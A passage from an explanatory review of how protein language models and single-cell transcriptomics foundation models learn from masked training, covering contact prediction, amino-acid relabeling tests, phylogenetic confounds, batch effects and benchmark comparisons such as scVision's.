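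The method needs about 19 model runs per residue. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, got better results from most masked models with a single run by averaging a few attention heads, the components that pass information between positions. Neither method worked on the study's two next-token protein models, but those also differed from the masked models in other ways.

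### Folding physics or stored statistics

ESM-2 predicts contacts from a single sequence better when the protein has more relatives in its training data. Zhang and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has learned how physical forces fold a chain, since the laws of physics are the same for a protein with no relatives. The model might instead match the sequence to similar proteins and use stored information about which positions vary together in them.

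They also tested *isoforms*, the shorter versions of a protein that cells sometimes make by leaving out part of a gene's message. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the usual helices. Without them, residues normally shielded from water would be exposed, so the rest of the chain probably can't keep its usual shape. ESMFold, which predicts whole structures from ESM-2's representation, still predicted almost the same shape for the remaining part as in the complete protein, with a typical deviation of 0.81 ångströms. Most of the 18 isoforms in the study gave similar results.

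AlphaFold2's predictions had the same error, with a deviation of only 0.49 ångströms, although it was trained on known structures and takes an alignment as input. The error is therefore not unique to masked training. Zhang and colleagues had no measured structures for the isoforms, so the predictions are implausible but not known to be wrong.

If ESM-2 recalls statistics, it could store them for whole protein families or for pairs of short segments. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues masked everything except two interacting segments of 11 residues and then gradually revealed more of the sequence. For segments close together in the chain, ESM-2 recovered half of the contacts once about 16 residues were visible on the outer side of each. Revealing neighbouring residues was roughly three times as effective as revealing the same number at random. Contacts often appeared abruptly. In the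 protein SusD, ESM-2 predicted none of the contact between two helices when 13 neighbours were visible on each side, and all of it when 14 were.

This suggests that the model looks up pairs of segments, though a visible stretch might also help it recognise the whole protein. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues combine the two ideas in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, arguing that short motifs control whether the model recognises a larger unit.

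A rough calculation shows that storing the couplings between positions is feasible. Storing them for all pairs of positions in 20,000 protein families, each 256 residues long, would take about 261 billion parameters. Keeping only four partners per position reduces this to about 4 billion, and ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters.

Thorstenson's results also point towards recall. Thorstenson tested 29 proteins whose structures appeared after ESM-2's training data and that had no close match in a large sequence database. The share of correct contacts was 30 to 36 percentage points lower than on the usual test proteins. Thorstenson treats this gap as an upper limit on the effect of familiarity, because the new proteins may also be harder.

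### Renaming the amino acids

*Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) tests the common view that accurate contact maps prove protein models use coevolution, as the Potts model does. The test renames the amino acids, as in a substitution cipher. For example, every L in every sequence of a family might become W, and every W might become D. If K at position 10 always occurred with E at position 50, their new letters still always occur together at those positions. The renamed alignment contains exactly the same information as the original.

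A Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment must find the same contacts. Let $\pi(a)$ be the new letter for $a$, and move each coupling to the new letters:

$$e^{\pi}_{ij}(\pi(a), \pi(b)) = e_{ij}(a, b).$$

If we reorder the values of $h_i$ in the same way, every conditional probability and the pseudolikelihood stay the same. The contact score for a pair combines all its couplings, so their order doesn't affect it. The proof requires that the fitting method treats all amino acids alike and that the symbol for a gap in the alignment keeps its meaning.

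Batra and Keluskar used three kinds of renaming. *Random* renaming could turn any amino acid into any other. *Within-class* renaming swapped only similar ones, such as the positively charged K and R. *Cross-class* renaming moved each affected amino acid into a different chemical group. They took each model's $L/2$ strongest contacts for the original sequence and measured the share that the model still predicted after renaming. For ESM-2, they averaged this share over nine short proteins.

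| Model | Renaming | 2 letters | 6 letters | 10 letters | 20 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | Random | 0.702 | 0.354 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| | Within-class | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.655 |
| | Cross-class | 0.570 | 0.247 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| MSA Transformer | Random | 0.775 | 0.471 | 0.244 | 0.147 |
| | Within-class | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.640 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY | Random | 0.559 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
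| | Within-class | 0.770 | 0.671 | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Potts model | Any | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last column, within-class renaming changed only 15 letters because five amino acids have no close partner. Cross-class renaming changed 14 to 16 letters.

The number of changed residues does not explain the difference. In the protein cytochrome c, within-class renaming altered 76 of 104 positions, and ESM-2 kept 70% of its contacts. When Batra and Keluskar put random amino acids at the same 76 positions, ESM-2 kept about 1%. Using a larger model didn't help. After random renaming of all 20 letters, the smallest ESM-2 model kept 4.2% of its contacts and the largest, with 3 billion parameters, kept 3.5%.

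Renaming also made ESM-2's predicted contacts less accurate when checked against measured structures. For ubiquitin, 73.7% of them were real before renaming and 5.3% afterwards, while the Potts model stayed at 31.6%. ESM-2 also became much worse at predicting how harmful a mutation would be.

ESM-2 has a disadvantage in this test. The researchers refitted the Potts model to the renamed alignment, but gave ESM-2 only a single renamed sequence. A model that stores couplings for thousands of families has to identify from the letters which ones apply, so it would fail here even if everything it had stored came from coevolution. The result for MSA Transformer is stronger evidence, because this masked model takes the whole alignment as input. It had all the statistics that the Potts model used, and still kept only 14.7% of its contacts.

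Renamed sequences are also unlike anything in the training data. To test whether this explains the failure, Batra and Keluskar measured the probability ESM-2 assigned to them. With random renaming, the probability stopped falling after six letters, but the share of contacts ESM-2 retained continued to fall, from 0.354 to 0.015. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since the probability may have had little further to fall. Within-class renaming provides stronger evidence, because the probability kept falling while ESM-2 retained about two thirds of its contacts.

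### Whether using the letters is a fault

The letters in a protein sequence stand for amino acids with different properties. Leucine avoids water and lysine carries a charge, so replacing every leucine with lysine gives a different molecule, which would almost certainly not fold into the old shape. Even a perfect simulation of folding physics would therefore fail the renaming test, without making an error. The true contacts stay the same only if we read the new letters as new names for the old amino acids, and nothing in the input indicates this to a model trained on ordinary sequences.

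The failure rules out the claim that these models calculate contacts only from how columns vary together. It does not show whether the models use the letters as a guide to chemistry or to recognise familiar families. Some evidence favours chemistry. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), protein models group amino acids by charge and by how strongly they avoid water, although the models are not given these properties. But the same review concludes that the models do not represent the forces that drive folding.

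The models' tolerance of within-class renaming fits either explanation. Batra and Keluskar took their classes from a table of the most common substitutions in evolution, so a model that had memorised many families would have seen those substitutions too. The tolerance also varies between proteins. After within-class renaming, ESM-2 kept 68% of its contacts for ubiquitin but only 7% for protein G.

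A model may sometimes need very little information about a protein to appear to know its family. *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* shuffled the residues in proteins from six families, which keeps the number of each amino acid but destroys their order. In all four models tested, the representations separated the families about as well as they had before shuffling.

The isoforms are a better test of whether a model has learned physics or is recalling stored pairs of segments, because the two should lead to different predictions for a protein with a missing piece. Recalling stored pairs works for thousands of natural families but seems to fail for isoforms. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on which proteins a biologist wants to study.

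### Correlations from shared ancestry

Two positions can vary together without touching in the folded protein. Suppose a protein family split into two branches long ago. Early in one branch, position 10 changed from R to Q and, independently, position 50 changed from V to T. If the alignment contains 100 descendants from each branch, R occurs with V 100 times and Q with T 100 times. This perfect correlation comes from only two mutations, but a masked model can still use it to fill in either residue. Many other positions also reveal the branch, so ancestry is redundant in the same way as a scanner's tint.

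Masked training teaches models about ancestry. In *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022) used MSA Transformer's attention values to predict the share of positions at which two sequences differ, a rough measure of how distantly they are related. In each of 15 protein families, a simple regression explained more than 84% of the variation among sequences not used to fit it. A network with random weights did far worse on a similar task. With Rahbar's brain scans, by contrast, untrained networks revealed the site just as well as trained ones.

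Lupo and colleagues tested whether shared ancestry makes contacts harder to identify. They used Potts models to generate artificial alignments, one set with independent sequences and another with sequences related by a family tree, and treated the models' strongest couplings as the true contacts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, adding the tree lowered the average score of a newly fitted Potts model from 0.88 to 0.64, and that of MSA Transformer from 0.75 to 0.68. MSA Transformer was therefore better at separating contacts from ancestry. The Potts model's higher score without a tree is to be expected, because Potts models generated the data.

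Biologists can also remove most of the problem beforehand. Khatri, Levy and Haldane (2025), in *Phylogenetic Corrections and Higher-Order Sequence Statistics in Protein Families*, dropped one sequence from every pair that was more than 50% identical, which reduced one family from 73,000 sequences to 12,900. The Potts model then reproduced combinations of amino acids at several positions better than MSA Transformer. But the study covered only two families and used MSA Transformer to generate new sequences, which it was not trained to do.

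The filter works because biologists already know that close relatives inflate the counts. Ancestry interferes with finding a protein's structure, but it is what someone reconstructing the protein's evolution wants to find.

### Filling in the genes of a cell

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but a nerve cell and a liver cell use different ones. *Single-cell RNA sequencing* counts the RNA copies of each gene in individual cells. Models such as Geneformer and CellPLM learn from these counts by hiding some of a cell's genes and predicting them from the others. Their developers hope that the resulting representations can be used to identify a cell's type in tissues and studies the model has never seen.

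A *batch* is a set of samples processed together, and differences in processing between batches cause *batch effects*. For example, if one laboratory's equipment misses more RNA molecules, many weakly active genes will appear switched off in all of that laboratory's cells. A model can then infer the laboratory from part of a cell's profile, which helps it fill in the rest.

Bendidi, Whitfield and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Transcriptomics Foundation Models for Perturbation Analysis*, measured batch effects by looking at each cell's nearest neighbours in the representation. If $p_c$ is the share of neighbours from batch $c$, with closer ones counting for more, the score is

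$$\frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}.$$

With two batches, the score is 2 if the neighbours are evenly mixed, 1.22 if they are split nine to one, and 1 if they all come from the same batch. Placing cells at random would also mix the batches well, so researchers must check separately that the representation preserves biological information. On data from cells with altered genes, Bendidi and colleagues found that PCA and scVI, a smaller neural network, were more useful than the large models of the time.

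### Simple methods in 2026

Simple methods were still competitive two years later. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) ranked the genes within each cell, converted the ranks to a standard scale, and compared the result with the average profile of each known cell type. Because the method treats each cell separately, the ranks change relatively little when a machine detects half as many molecules from every gene.

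Souza and Mehta first used labelled testis cells from one mammal to identify those of another, across eight species. They measured performance by F1 averaged over cell types, so rare types count as much as common ones. The simple method scored 0.679 and Geneformer 0.639. TranscriptFormer, a larger model that learns to generate cells rather than fill in masks, scored 0.515. The comparison doesn't isolate the representations, because they fitted a different classifier to the large models.

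On human cells from 26 tissues, they added PCA and used the same classifier for every model. TranscriptFormer scored slightly higher, at 0.911 compared with 0.887. But they randomly split each tissue's cells into training and test sets, so cells from the same batch could be in both, and batch effects do little to lower scores in such a test.

*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (Chen, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared six large models and found that none was consistently best. On cells from the aorta, agreement between CellPLM's clusters and experts' cell types scored 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On bone marrow from several donors, sites and technologies, the score was 0.31. The bone marrow contained 45 cell types, many closely related, so batch effects were not the only difficulty.

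### A cell drawn as an image

scVision, a model from July 2026, did better than simple methods in a stricter test. Yesiloglu, Mostafa and colleagues (2026), in *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography*, arranged 10,816 genes on a square grid so that genes that are often active together sit near each other. Each cell then becomes an image whose brightness shows how active the genes are. They trained scVision, a masked autoencoder, on 72 million of these images, hiding 75% of the patches.

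They kept about 25 whole studies out of the training data. To label a cell from one of these, they used the frozen representation to find its 20 nearest neighbours in a reference collection from other studies. The test therefore includes the differences between laboratories that a random split hides. The table shows accuracy averaged over cell types. The simple methods, which included logistic regression and decision trees, used their own classifiers.

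| Tissue | scVision | Best other large model | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 0.47 | 0.40 | at most 0.40 |
| Ovary | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Malformed brain cortex | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Intestine with Crohn's disease | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Retina | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Several organs | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

scVision came first on all six, though its lead over the best simple method was only 0.03 or 0.04 on three of them. On those three, the best simple method also beat every other large model. Souza and Mehta did not test scVision, and Yesiloglu and colleagues did not test the ranking method, so it remains unclear which would win under the same conditions.

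Yesiloglu and colleagues attribute much of the success to the arrangement of the genes. When they moved the genes to random positions, accuracy on the intestine fell from 0.52 to 0.29. But the network had been trained on the original arrangement, so the fall doesn't show that a network trained on a random arrangement would do as badly. Renaming the amino acids for ESM-2 has the same weakness as a control.

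scVision did not succeed by removing batch effects. On eight other collections, it kept cell types apart better on average than any other method but mixed the batches less well than the other large models. Its combined score of 0.519 was practically the same as the 0.520 of both scGPT and scVI. A representation can therefore retain traces of the laboratory and still identify cells from a new one, much as camera traces did little harm to image models unless they were correlated with the classes.

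Some differences between laboratories affected scVision. When Yesiloglu and colleagues reduced the RNA counts of new cells to a tenth, its F1 score fell to 0.20, while scGPT, which had scored about the same as scVision on the full counts, scored 0.28. Removing 70% of the genes at random did not hurt scVision's performance, perhaps because it had also been trained with most of the image hidden.

The right answer is also less independent of the model's input for cells than for proteins. X-rays reveal a protein's contacts without using the sequences of its relatives, whereas experts usually assign cell types from the same kind of gene counts that the models take as input. When Chen and colleagues tested models on slices of mouse hippocampus without further training, none scored above 0.13 for agreement with the labelled regions, yet several produced stripes that resembled the tissue's real layers.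 They suggest that the labels draw sharp boundaries where the tissue changes gradually. If so, some of the disagreement comes from the labels rather than the models.
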